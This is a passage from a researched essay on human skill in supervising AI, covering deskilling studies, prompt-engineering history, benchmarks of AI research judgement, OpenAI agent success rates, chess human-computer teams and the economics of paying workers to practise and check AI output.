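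The difference matters because checking AI draws almost entirely on the skills that faded. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent for a sales forecast. The agent leaves out returned goods in its third step, so by the ninth step the total is about 6% too high. To catch this, the analyst has to know roughly what the total should be, remember what went into it, and work backwards to the step that went wrong. That is much like keeping track of an aircraft without a map. The analyst may still be able to type spreadsheet formulas quickly, but that skill is like hand-flying and won't help much here.

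Most office work involves little that resembles hand-flying, so the pilots' reassuring results on that skill may not apply to people who write, code or analyse for a living. But some mental skills probably last longer than others, as they did for the engineer in The New Atlantis, and those that matter most for checking AI may not be the first to fade.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged while the automation flies. If that is right, supervisors could stay in practice without doing the work by hand by predicting what the AI should do next and noticing when it does something else. They probably won't stay in practice if they check only after the AI has finished.

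### How sure people are of their own checks

People who are losing the ability to check an AI would be safer if they knew it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university about this three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 people taking part. Each survey had four math problems, ranging from a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. People could use ChatGPT, and those who did then said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

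People got 95.2% of answers right on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The share who thought they could prove their answer was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it. So some people trusted an answer they knew they couldn't verify, and others thought they could verify an answer that was wrong.

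The first group is better off because someone who knows they can't check an answer can ask a colleague, while the second group has no reason to ask anybody. The accountants might have avoided a lot of trouble if they had known what they couldn't check.

These figures are rough because confidence was self-reported and the group was so small that a single answer moves a percentage by four or five points. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence, so the shares may not all describe the same group. There was no comparison group without AI, and people joined and left between surveys.

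The study also doesn't show that anyone's skill faded. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7% between the first survey and the last, but the reported drop in accuracy compares easy problems with hard ones, rather than earlier months with later ones. The participants were also not experienced workers checking AI in their own field. The study does suggest that people's confidence drops much more slowly than their accuracy as problems get harder, so an employer can't rely on staff to say when a problem is too hard for them.

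### Practice without AI, simulators and retraining

The most popular remedy is to have people work without AI some of the time. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulations, and to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. In another letter on the Polish study, two Israeli doctors recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees. Both proposals are sensible, but neither letter includes evidence that its proposal works.

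The Polish clinics had in effect already tried practice without AI, since their software was off on some days. If the fall in detection was real, that much practice didn't prevent it. The Japanese hospital had a similar arrangement, with AI in only half its rooms, and saw no decline. Neither study varied the amount of practice to see whether it made a difference.

What people do on days without AI may matter. A doctor who treats such a day as an ordinary one with a tool missing might look no harder than usual. If the problem is attention, a reminder or quick feedback on what the doctor missed might help more than extra practice. The Polish study mentions techniques that make people stop and think before deciding, but it too presents them as something to test.

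In the last phase, the Norwegian doctors worked without AI for a longer period, and the experienced ones ended up about where they had started. Nobody measured their unaided skill during the phase with AI, so this result is equally consistent with their losing skill and regaining it through a few months of ordinary work, or never losing any.

The accountants are better evidence that people can recover a skill, although it took them a long time. They studied the tax rules, worked backwards through the old software's files to see how it had reached its figures, and wrote manuals for one another. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent people to outside courses. It had also offered training while it used the software, but one accountant recalled not paying attention because the software already handled everything. This time attendance was compulsory, and people had a reason to listen.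 By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the software, their skills were clearly improving. One accountant said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to look up the instructions all the time.

Nobody tested how much skill they had regained or which of these measures helped most. They also had advantages others might lack. The old files still existed, the consultants still knew the rules, and a balance sheet that doesn't match is a clear sign of a problem. A team that had never done the work by hand would have had less skill to recover.

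Simulators are good at revealing lost skills, and Casner and colleagues used one to find the pilots' weak points. It is less clear from this research whether simulator sessions prevent the loss. Airline pilots already have regular simulator training and checks, so the pilots in the experiment had presumably had them too, yet they still struggled to keep track of the flight without a map. This may be because they had practised other skills in those sessions. Casner and colleagues didn't test whether a different kind of session would have helped.

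In June 2026, Mori told Scientific American, for its article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". That fairly describes colonoscopy. For office work, the accountants' experience suggests that retraining can succeed, but that a firm may not realize it needs retraining until it no longer has the software.

Employers could find out sooner by testing people. Greengrass proposes giving clinicians occasional cases without AI, to see how well they do and adjust how much help they get afterwards. The cases have to be comparable in difficulty, because people tend to get the most help from AI with the hardest ones. A doctor who did badly after receiving a lot of help might have lost skill or just had difficult patients.

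The pilots' results suggest that such tests and any practice sessions should focus on following the work and finding faults. An accounting firm could give someone a tax report with one step left out and ask what is missing. This would take less time than preparing the whole report by hand, and it would have exposed the Finnish firm's problem while the old software was still running.

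## Will skill in using AI keep its value as AI improves?

Skill in using AI can lose its value because a new model makes a technique useless, or because AI takes over the supervising. Weavers' skills lost value in both ways, but slowly. Lowell weavers no longer had to watch for empty shuttles once the weft fork arrived in the 1870s, and from the 1890s automatic looms also put in fresh yarn. Most of the women who had learned the job in the 1830s had left the mills long before these changes, whereas people who work with AI get a new model every few months.

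So far, some of the best-known tricks for wording prompts have lasted only a few years, while the ability to say clearly what you want has stayed useful. It is much harder to predict how long people will need to check AI's work. In AI research, AI already does some of the judging that many people expected to keep doing themselves.

### Tricks that stopped working

The language models of 2022 were very sensitive to wording. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and one OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model had tended to answer at once, but the added words led it to write out the intermediate sums, which it could use to reach the answer.

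A year later, in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had AI models search for better phrases. The best one for a Google model began "Take a deep breath". With it, the model scored 80.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% with the human-written "Let's think step by step" and 34% with no phrase.

AI companies then began training models to reason before they answered. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still helped to tell newer models to think step by step. Two OpenAI reasoning models gained about 3 percentage points but took 20% to 80% longer to answer. The gain hardly justified the extra time, though a similar prompt had quadrupled a model's score three years earlier.

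Anyone who learned that phrase in 2022 lost very little, because it took a minute to learn. Old habits can do more harm when people don't notice they are outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor had instructed earlier models to be thorough when gathering information. GPT-5 was already thorough, so the same instruction made it search repeatedly on small tasks.

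### What became of the prompt engineer

In early 2023, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at a salary of up to $335,000. Two years later, the Wall Street Journal ran an article called *The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete*. Searches for the role on the job site Indeed had risen from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30 per million. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) found only 72 such jobs among 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements.

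Prompting may still be useful despite this, as an ordinary part of other jobs. Typing pools closed partly because office workers learned to type their own letters, and typing is still a useful skill. If the same has happened to prompting, it would pass the functional test because it still gets good results, but fail the economic one because workers don't earn extra for a skill that everyone has.

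### What carries over to a new model

People can adapt to a better model quickly, even without knowing they have one. In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked nearly 1,900 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, with ten tries each. They randomly assigned each person either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies.

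To find out why, the researchers ran prompts written for one model through the other. About half of the improvement came from the better model, and the rest came from people writing longer, more descriptive prompts for it. When software rewrote people's prompts automatically, they lost 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3.

The people in this experiment could see the target picture, so they knew exactly what they wanted. In an office, working that out is often most of the job. The loss from automatic rewriting seems to conflict with the other image experiment, in which occasional users caught up with frequent ones when the system drew out what they had in mind. The results probably differ because automatic rewriting guessed at the missing details, while the other system got them from the user.

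Some kinds of knowledge therefore seem much more likely than others to outlast a model:

| What a person has learned | What a better model does to it |
|---|---|
| A phrase that makes the model reason | Makes it useless, once the model reasons without being told |
| A rule against a particular bad habit, such as Sumner's ban on long excuses | Makes it useless if the habit goes, though new habits may need new rules |
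| Which tasks the model gets wrong | Makes it misleading until the person tests the new model |
| How to state a goal, its limits and what they have already tried | Leaves most of it useful, though a model that asks good questions needs less |
| How to recognise a good result | Leaves it useful for as long as a person judges the result |

The skills in the bottom two rows are also the least new. Good managers could explain a task clearly before AI existed, and an accountant recognises a wrong total because of years in accounting. This counts against the view that new skills replace old ones, because the longest-lasting parts of supervisory skill may be mostly clear communication and skill in the field itself.

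Newer models don't always need less help from users. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. He had thought "those days were behind us". People who knew how to set up a task for the model could still get a lot out of it, but most of the feedback he saw was negative. This is one reviewer's impression, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

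So skill at handling a difficult model can become valuable again. Someone who had learned over the previous year that models usually understood them might have been worse prepared for this one than someone who still spelled everything out.

### Can AI do the judging?

People often say that AI will leave taste, or judgement, to humans. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics, who agree on little else, think taste is uniquely human. But "judgement" covers different things. Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what to want from being able to check what you got. They think relying on AI could erode the ability to check, but see no obvious reason it would erode knowing what to want. The evidence from late 2026 is mostly about checking and choosing between options after somebody has set the goal.

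AI models did very well on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well they design experiments and learn from the results. The test used eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model under test proposed experiments, a separate AI wrote the code and ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

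The measure was how much computing time experts and models needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing time to reach a score that took an expert 40. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

That is a serious blow to the idea that AI will do the work while people decide what to try. But Jaffe and Sherburn also found several limits:

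- Somebody else had already chosen the problem. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.
- Every experiment came back with a clear score. When the researchers hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by about half, although with only four problems this could be due to chance.
- The best experts were more careful about luck. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
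- None of the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component. But none of the experts' solutions did either, so this isn't much of a point in people's favour.

The experts also had to design experiments and interpret results without AI. So TasteVal shows that Opus 5.5 beat experts working alone, but not whether an expert supervising Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 working alone.

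AI did much worse when there was no score to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI safety researchers rate proposals for new research, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their choice in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

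This is weaker evidence that judgement will stay with people than the 77% agreement among researchers makes it look. When they rated proposals separately, they agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and the study kept only the judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% when the study also dropped pairs of proposals with similar ratings. The models had no such discussion. With so few pairs of proposals, each model's score could also be off by about 10 points. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagrees with experts isn't necessarily wrong.

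Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 research proposals that models wrote using only papers available in 2025. The models chose much the same broad directions as the papers people published in 2026, but their concrete approaches matched those papers far less closely. But the test measures resemblance to what people did, so it would count an excellent idea that nobody had in 2026 as a failure.

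Across these results, AI seems to overtake people first on tasks where feedback is quick and clear. People may keep an advantage for longer on tasks where feedback is slow or absent. But on those tasks, supervisors also find it hardest to learn from their mistakes, and even experts often disagree about what is good.

### Supervising inside an AI company

OpenAI's own staff are further into this change than most workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how its agents do on real research tasks, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

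| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. That would be an example of a supervisory skill gaining value, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of better models.

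Supervisors still have plenty to do when agents succeed 46% of the time. If a researcher delegates 100 of these tasks, 54 don't succeed unaided, and unless the agents reliably report their failures, somebody has to check all 100 to find them. Checking can even increase as agents improve, because people delegate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put agents' work in mid-August at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher. The Lowell weavers were given more looms in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that a few of OpenAI's researchers seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them more hesitantly.

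In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they watch a model being trained and look for trouble, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Watching a long process for signs of trouble is close to what Bainbridge's operators did, and people do it badly. So AI won't necessarily learn to do the work before it learns to supervise it, and some kinds of supervising may be among the first tasks it takes over.

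People still handled the larger decisions. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. The small share of planning is weak evidence, though, because a decision that sets the course of a project may take only one sentence. The Rundown AI reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgement in interviews and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out soon afterwards. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

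### What happened in chess

Chess players have already experienced something similar. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes playing Veselin Topalov this way in 1998. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, because Topalov's computer could calculate tactics as well as Kasparov's.

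An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of players and computers. Teams of people and computers did better than even the strongest computers alone. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

This is probably the best historical evidence for the replacement view. The amateurs knew far less about chess than the grandmasters but made up for it with their skill in supervising computers. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Average Is Over* (2013), treated such teams as a model for the future of work. Human help may still have been useful in 2014. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that teams won 53 games in one tournament that year and computers alone won 42, though those totals aren't adjusted for how many of each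 took part.

The advantage of adding a human then faded. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, without losing any of 100 games. Nobody can say exactly when human help stopped being useful, because by then there were few tournaments for people playing with computers. It remained useful for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for fifteen or twenty. Correspondence players are still allowed to use computers and take days over a move, but the great majority of top-level games are now draws. People still play and watch chess, and they train with computers, but there is hardly any demand for the skill those two amateurs had.

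Human help may stop being useful sooner in other work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, GPT-4, released in 2023, needed far more computing time than the experts. Its efficiency was 0.03, compared with 1 for the experts. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 little more than three years later. A person can also stop adding anything without realising it. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which doctors scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

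But chess is an extreme case, because its rules define winning. Users don't have to explain to a chess program what they want, and they can't replace the goal with a more useful one once the computer has mastered the game. We can therefore learn a lot from chess about how long people can improve a machine's choices when the goal is fixed, but almost nothing about work in which people have to decide on the goal.

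### Whether people can keep moving up

Some people conclude that skill in supervising AI will matter only briefly. One is a blogger who used to think that developing taste took long immersion in a community, but changed their mind after reading how much of its own research Anthropic now leaves to AI (*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*). For this conclusion to hold, AI must learn to judge well without clear scores, and TASTE provides little evidence of that so far. AI must also become good at working out what people want, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have been a step backwards in this respect. People must also let AI make the decisions, or approve its decisions so automatically that their own skill no longer matters.

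All of that is plausible. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months, but that is still a short time compared with a career.

Others think people will keep moving up to the next level of judgement, as programmers did when compilers took over machine code. A programmer who used to check individual lines might check designs, then decide which products to build. This can continue only if there is a higher level where people still do better than AI, and if they can learn to work there without years of practice at the level below. Nilsson's operators and the engineers at Anthropic both give reasons to doubt that people can skip that practice.

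People also have to learn each level fast enough. Suppose a new kind of judgement takes nine months to learn. If AI takes it over after three years, people get more than two years of use from what they learned. If AI takes it over after six months, they won't have finished learning it. The new weavers at Lowell took six months or longer to learn their job, and they got much better feedback than most supervisors do.

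AI might help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which two capable models argued for different answers and a weaker judge had to choose. When the models had information that the judge lacked, their debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 88%. In other settings, the gains shrank or disappeared. If debate also works on harder problems, a supervisor's next skill might be questioning AI systems that disagree.

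Deciding what to want is the part of the work that people are most likely to keep, but much of it may be a matter of authority rather than skill. A couple can choose between two designs for their house without any training, because it is their house. They would probably choose better if they had lived in several houses and knew which features become annoying after a year. That knowledge would become less valuable if an AI could explain well enough what each design would be like to live in.

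## Will employers pay for the new skills and the practice behind them?

Employers pay well for people who can build AI systems, but so far they seem to pay little extra for skill in using them. They have even less reason to pay for practice, because a firm that gives workers time to practise loses output straight away, and the workers may then take the skill to a competitor.

### What AI skills add to pay

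The highest recent estimate of the pay premium for AI skills comes from the consulting firm PwC. Its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that salaries in job advertisements that mention AI skills were 62% higher than in other advertisements in the same sector, up from 57% a year earlier.

Much of that gap may have nothing to do with AI, because a sector contains very different jobs. A software company might pay engineers $120,000 and office assistants $50,000, with nothing extra for AI skills. If engineers make up 90% of the jobs that mention AI and half of the others, the jobs that mention AI will pay $113,000 on average and the rest $85,000. Under PwC's method, that difference would appear as a 33% premium for AI skills.

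Other estimates are lower. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2025), in *Pay and Beyond*, sampled ten million American job advertisements and adjusted for industry, education, experience and state, but not occupation. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) gives a British estimate from researchers at Oxford. UNLEASH (2026), a human resources trade publication, reports separate figures from the International Monetary Fund for building AI and using it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official pay records.

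| Source | What it measured | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | AI skills, compared with other jobs in the sector, worldwide, 2025 | 62% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | AI skills, allowing for industry, education and experience, US, end of 2025 | Almost 30% |
| World Economic Forum | AI skills, UK | 23% |
| A study cited by Castaneda and colleagues | AI and cybersecurity skills, UK | About 9% |
| UNLEASH, on the IMF's figures | Skill in developing AI, US | Over 8% |
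| UNLEASH, on the IMF's figures | Skill in using AI, US | About 2% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Effect of AI chatbots on earnings, Denmark, to December 2024 | None found, and anything above 2% ruled out |

Of these figures, the 2% pay premium for skill in using AI comes closest to showing what employers pay for supervisory skill, and it is about what other new skills add. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the IMF study behind these figures, found that about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies lists at least one new skill. The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) puts the pay premium for such vacancies at about 3% in the US and UK, and as much as 15% where an advertisement lists several new skills.

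The Danish result is a little less discouraging than it looks. It is an average over everyone in the survey who started using chatbots, however well they used them, so a few very skilled users could have earned more without noticeably raising it. Some people also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more useful. And the records stop in December 2024, before most people had AI agents to supervise. But employers were already creating new tasks in overseeing AI by then, and average pay hadn't risen.

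Figures based on job advertisements can also change suspiciously fast. PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026) reports that the British premium rose from 11% in 2024 to 34.2%. The skills seem unlikely to have tripled in value that quickly, and a change in which advertisements mention AI is a more likely explanation.

### Would these people have earned more anyway?

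People who list AI skills may earn more for reasons other than those skills. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, point out that these people may be more motivated, more adaptable or more likely to have gone to an elite university. The firms that want AI skills may also pay everyone more.

To get round this problem, the researchers showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked which candidate they would invite to an interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills. An office assistant's CV, for example, might list automated reporting or using AI to schedule meetings. Mentioning AI skills raised the probability of an invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points, and partly or fully offset the disadvantage of being older or having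 less education. The effect was weakest for graphic designers.

Recruiters value AI skills, or at least the mention of them. Candidates who simply said they had the skills did nearly as well as those with certificates. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, who gained up to 25 points from a university certificate in AI.

If a free line on a CV works almost as well as a certificate, many more people will add it, and employers will learn less from seeing it. Recruiters who often used AI also rewarded AI skills much more than those who rarely did. They may have been better at recognising a useful skill, or they may just have liked AI. Because all the recruiters were choosing imaginary candidates to interview, the experiment can't show how much employers would have paid them.

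### What employers now require

PwC also sorts jobs by whether AI can do the easier or the harder part of the work. It calls a recruiter's job "professionalised" because AI can take over easier tasks, such as screening CVs, and leave harder ones, such as negotiating contracts. It calls an inventory clerk's job "democratised" because AI can take over the harder task of managing the stock and leave the clerk to move boxes around a warehouse. PwC also puts software developers and finance managers in the democratised group.

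| | Professionalised jobs | Democratised jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advertised jobs | 22% | 52% |
| Growth in skills listed, 2018 to 2025 | 68% | 33% |
| Growth in number of advertisements, 2018 to 2025 | 39% | 17% |
| Growth in advertised salary, 2021 to 2025 | 37% | 26% |

The remaining jobs, such as those of chefs and mechanics, have little exposure to AI.

The table fits the idea that workers do better when AI leaves them the expert tasks. But employers listed a third more skills even for jobs that should now require less expertise. They may simply be writing longer job advertisements. A count of skills also doesn't measure how good someone has to be at any of them.

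A job can become more common as it becomes easier to do, without paying much better. AI can help childcare centre managers with budgets and regulations, so more people can do the job. Advertisements for these managers rose by 111% from 2019, but wages rose by only 8%. This roughly matches Autor's account of expertise, in which a skill earns extra pay only while it is scarce.

*Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) compares measures of progress in AI with changes between 2011 and 2025 in US government ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge each occupation requires. Within an occupation, the required proficiency rose for the capabilities most exposed to AI. But the occupations most exposed to AI required a narrower range of capabilities.

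These are associations, and one of the two measures of AI progress covers only 2023 to 2025. If the pattern is real, it could be a problem for checking AI's work. A programmer who asks what happens when two customers choose the same concert seat may be using knowledge that no longer appears in the job description.

In January 2026, Anthropic estimated what would be left of people's jobs after removing the tasks that AI already covers. The remaining tasks required less education on average, because AI is used more for tasks that require a lot of education.

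Anthropic did not call this a forecast, because the calculation holds the rest of a job fixed, while real employers would change it. An accountant who no longer calculates depreciation might spend the time advising clients instead of filing. Somebody may also have to check the work AI has taken over, and checking a tax return can require as much education as preparing one.

### What a firm gains from keeping people in practice

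Paying for a skill when hiring is different from paying to maintain it. *Managing the Human Fallback* models an employer with an AI that usually does better than the worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the job alone. The firm has to decide how much to involve the worker while the AI is running. The model works like this:

1. Let s be the share of tasks the worker would get right alone, and α the share the AI gets right when it works. The firm chooses h, the worker's involvement, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). While the AI works, the share of tasks done correctly is α + δh(s − α), where δ is how much the worker's involvement affects the result. Because s is lower than α, involving the worker reduces output.
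2. The AI fails with probability π. The worker then does the tasks alone and gets a share s of them right.
3. The worker's skill in the next period is s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s). Here γ is how fast skill fades when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast the worker learns. People learn most from an AI that works often enough to show them something and fails often enough to give them practice.
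4. Wages rise with skill, and every firm pays the same wage for the same skill.

The paper is theoretical, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the AI gets 80% of tasks right, the worker would get 50% right and the AI fails 10% of the time. Let δ = 0.5, γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. For every 1,000 tasks in each period:

| | Worker not involved | Worker fully involved |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly now | 770 | 635 |
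| Tasks the worker could do correctly alone next period | 419 | 514 |
| Tasks done correctly during AI failures next period | 42 | 51 |

The firm gives up 135 tasks now to gain about 9 later, and it will also have to pay the more skilled worker a higher wage. If it cares only about output over these two periods, it will let the skill fade.

A more reliable AI makes this worse. The level of involvement that just maintains a worker's skill is

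h = γ / (φπ + γ)

With the same numbers, that figure is 86% if the AI fails one time in ten and 98% if it fails one time in a hundred. So as the AI becomes more reliable, the worker needs more involvement to stay in practice, while the firm has less reason to provide it. Bainbridge described much the same irony in 1983.

The paper's main result is that if workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. They have the most to learn, and the firm can bring them up to the level it needs in an emergency without paying very high wages.

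If workers can move between two firms, the pattern can reverse. Both firms pay the same wages, so they compete by offering jobs that build skill. They put most of this effort into people who are already almost as good as the AI, so the people who most need practice may get the least. Involving workers close to the AI's level reduces output only slightly, and the extra skill is worth most to them.

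Mobility can also reduce practice overall. If workers give little weight to what a job will teach them, a firm gets little in return for training someone who may leave. In one of the paper's examples, one firm involves its workers fully, while a second doesn't involve them at all but benefits from the skill workers built at the first. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.73 compared with 7.47. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so the example shows what could happen more than what happens in a typical office.

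The model assumes that everyone can see when the AI has failed, so it leaves out mistakes in plausible work, such as a convincing legal memo, where checking matters most. A lawyer who catches such a mistake increases the firm's output, but in the model, involving someone less capable than the AI always reduces it.

The model also leaves out any harm from a failure beyond the lost tasks. Even without the higher wage, the practice in the illustration would pay for itself only if the tasks that come up when the AI fails were worth about 14 times as much as ordinary ones. That might be true of flying an airliner in bad weather, but probably not of writing a routine marketing report.

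Employers might find cheaper kinds of practice worth paying for, even in an office. The paper cites Boston Consulting Group research reporting that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. That may take only a few minutes. In the same research, about half of business leaders said they already saw skills eroding, and more than 60% expected this to become a real threat within three to five years.

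Firms may not act even if they know about the threat of skill loss. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker who looks ahead can still rationally choose a level of AI use that permanently reduces skill.

### Paying people to check

Careful checking may be expensive for firms. In a model by Bastani and Cachon, also described in *Managing the Human Fallback*, keeping people vigilant costs so much more as AI becomes more reliable that firms may prefer a less reliable AI.

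The rarer errors are, the larger the bonus needed to make checking for them worthwhile. Suppose checking a report properly takes $5 worth of effort, and the manager can see only whether the checker has caught an error. If one report in 20 contains an error, a bonus of $100 for each one caught covers the effort. If one in 200 does, the bonus has to be $1,000, and if one in 2,000 does, $10,000. The firm could pay for time spent checking instead, but people can look at a report for ten minutes without really checking it. Planting errors would help, because the manager could then decide how often there was something to find.

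The firm may not even know whether the checker's judgement is worth paying for. De Véricourt and Gürkan use verification bias to explain why a doctor who skips a biopsy may never learn whether that was right, and the same problem applies to employers.

A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it lends the money. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 100 applicants, and a loan officer overrules it for ten of them, eight of whom repay. If most of the other 90 would also have repaid, the officer should have overruled the AI more often, but if hardly any would have, the AI was mostly right. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, so neither the bank nor the officer can tell whose judgement is better overall.

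The bank could find out by lending to a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Some of those loans would go bad, and the bank would have to treat the losses as the cost of the information.

### Who pays to train newcomers

Training a newcomer is a bigger investment than keeping an experienced worker in practice. Fan cites models by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo in which automating junior tasks removes the work from which newcomers learn tacit skills, the kind that are hard to put into words and mostly picked up on the job. A new lawyer who drafts contracts for a partner, for example, also learns what the partner crosses out.

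A 1962 argument by the economist Gary Becker helps explain why employers might not replace that training. He argued that firms in a competitive market won't pay to teach skills that workers could use just as well at other firms, so trainees pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $50,000 a year. The trainee's drafts are worth $45,000 to the firm, and supervising the trainee takes $15,000 of senior lawyers' time. The firm loses $20,000 a year, which it accepts because it expects to have a good lawyer in a few years.

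Then AI becomes able to produce the same drafts for $5,000. The trainee's drafts are now worth no more than that to the firm, so its loss rises to $60,000 a year. The trainee would have to work for $10,000 a year to bring the loss back to $20,000, and few people can afford to do that.

Each firm can still hope to hire lawyers whom other firms have trained. If they all rely on others to do the training, there will be fewer trained lawyers to hire in ten years, even though no firm wanted that.

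AI could also make training cheaper by explaining the drafts and answering the trainee's questions, but in this example that could save at most the $15,000 of senior lawyers' time. It would help more if trainees with AI could do harder and more valuable work from the start. The mixed results for junior patent lawyers suggest that some trainees could do this.

Employers appear to be hiring fewer juniors. Fan cites two studies, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as early evidence of falls in junior hiring linked to AI adoption. According to PwC, the second study estimated a 16% decline in entry-level jobs in fields exposed to AI. In PwC's own survey of chief executives, 49% expected AI to reduce junior hiring over the next three years, while only 12% expected it to reduce senior hiring. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* also associates the spread of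 AI skills with lower employment in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and gain little from working alongside it. It describes this as a particular problem for young people.

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but junior programmers might have struggled to find work for a few years even without it.

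Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't removes some of this problem, since they all faced the same interest rates. But the early adopters may also have been the firms that had hired too many people. In PwC's chart, advertisements for early-career workers stopped growing only in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. PwC similarly warns that other shocks may have contributed, and about 73% of the advertisements were American.

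PwC examined American job advertisements for the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, advertisements grew by 35% for jobs that had begun to require traditionally senior skills, such as team building or managing people, and fell by 10% for the others.

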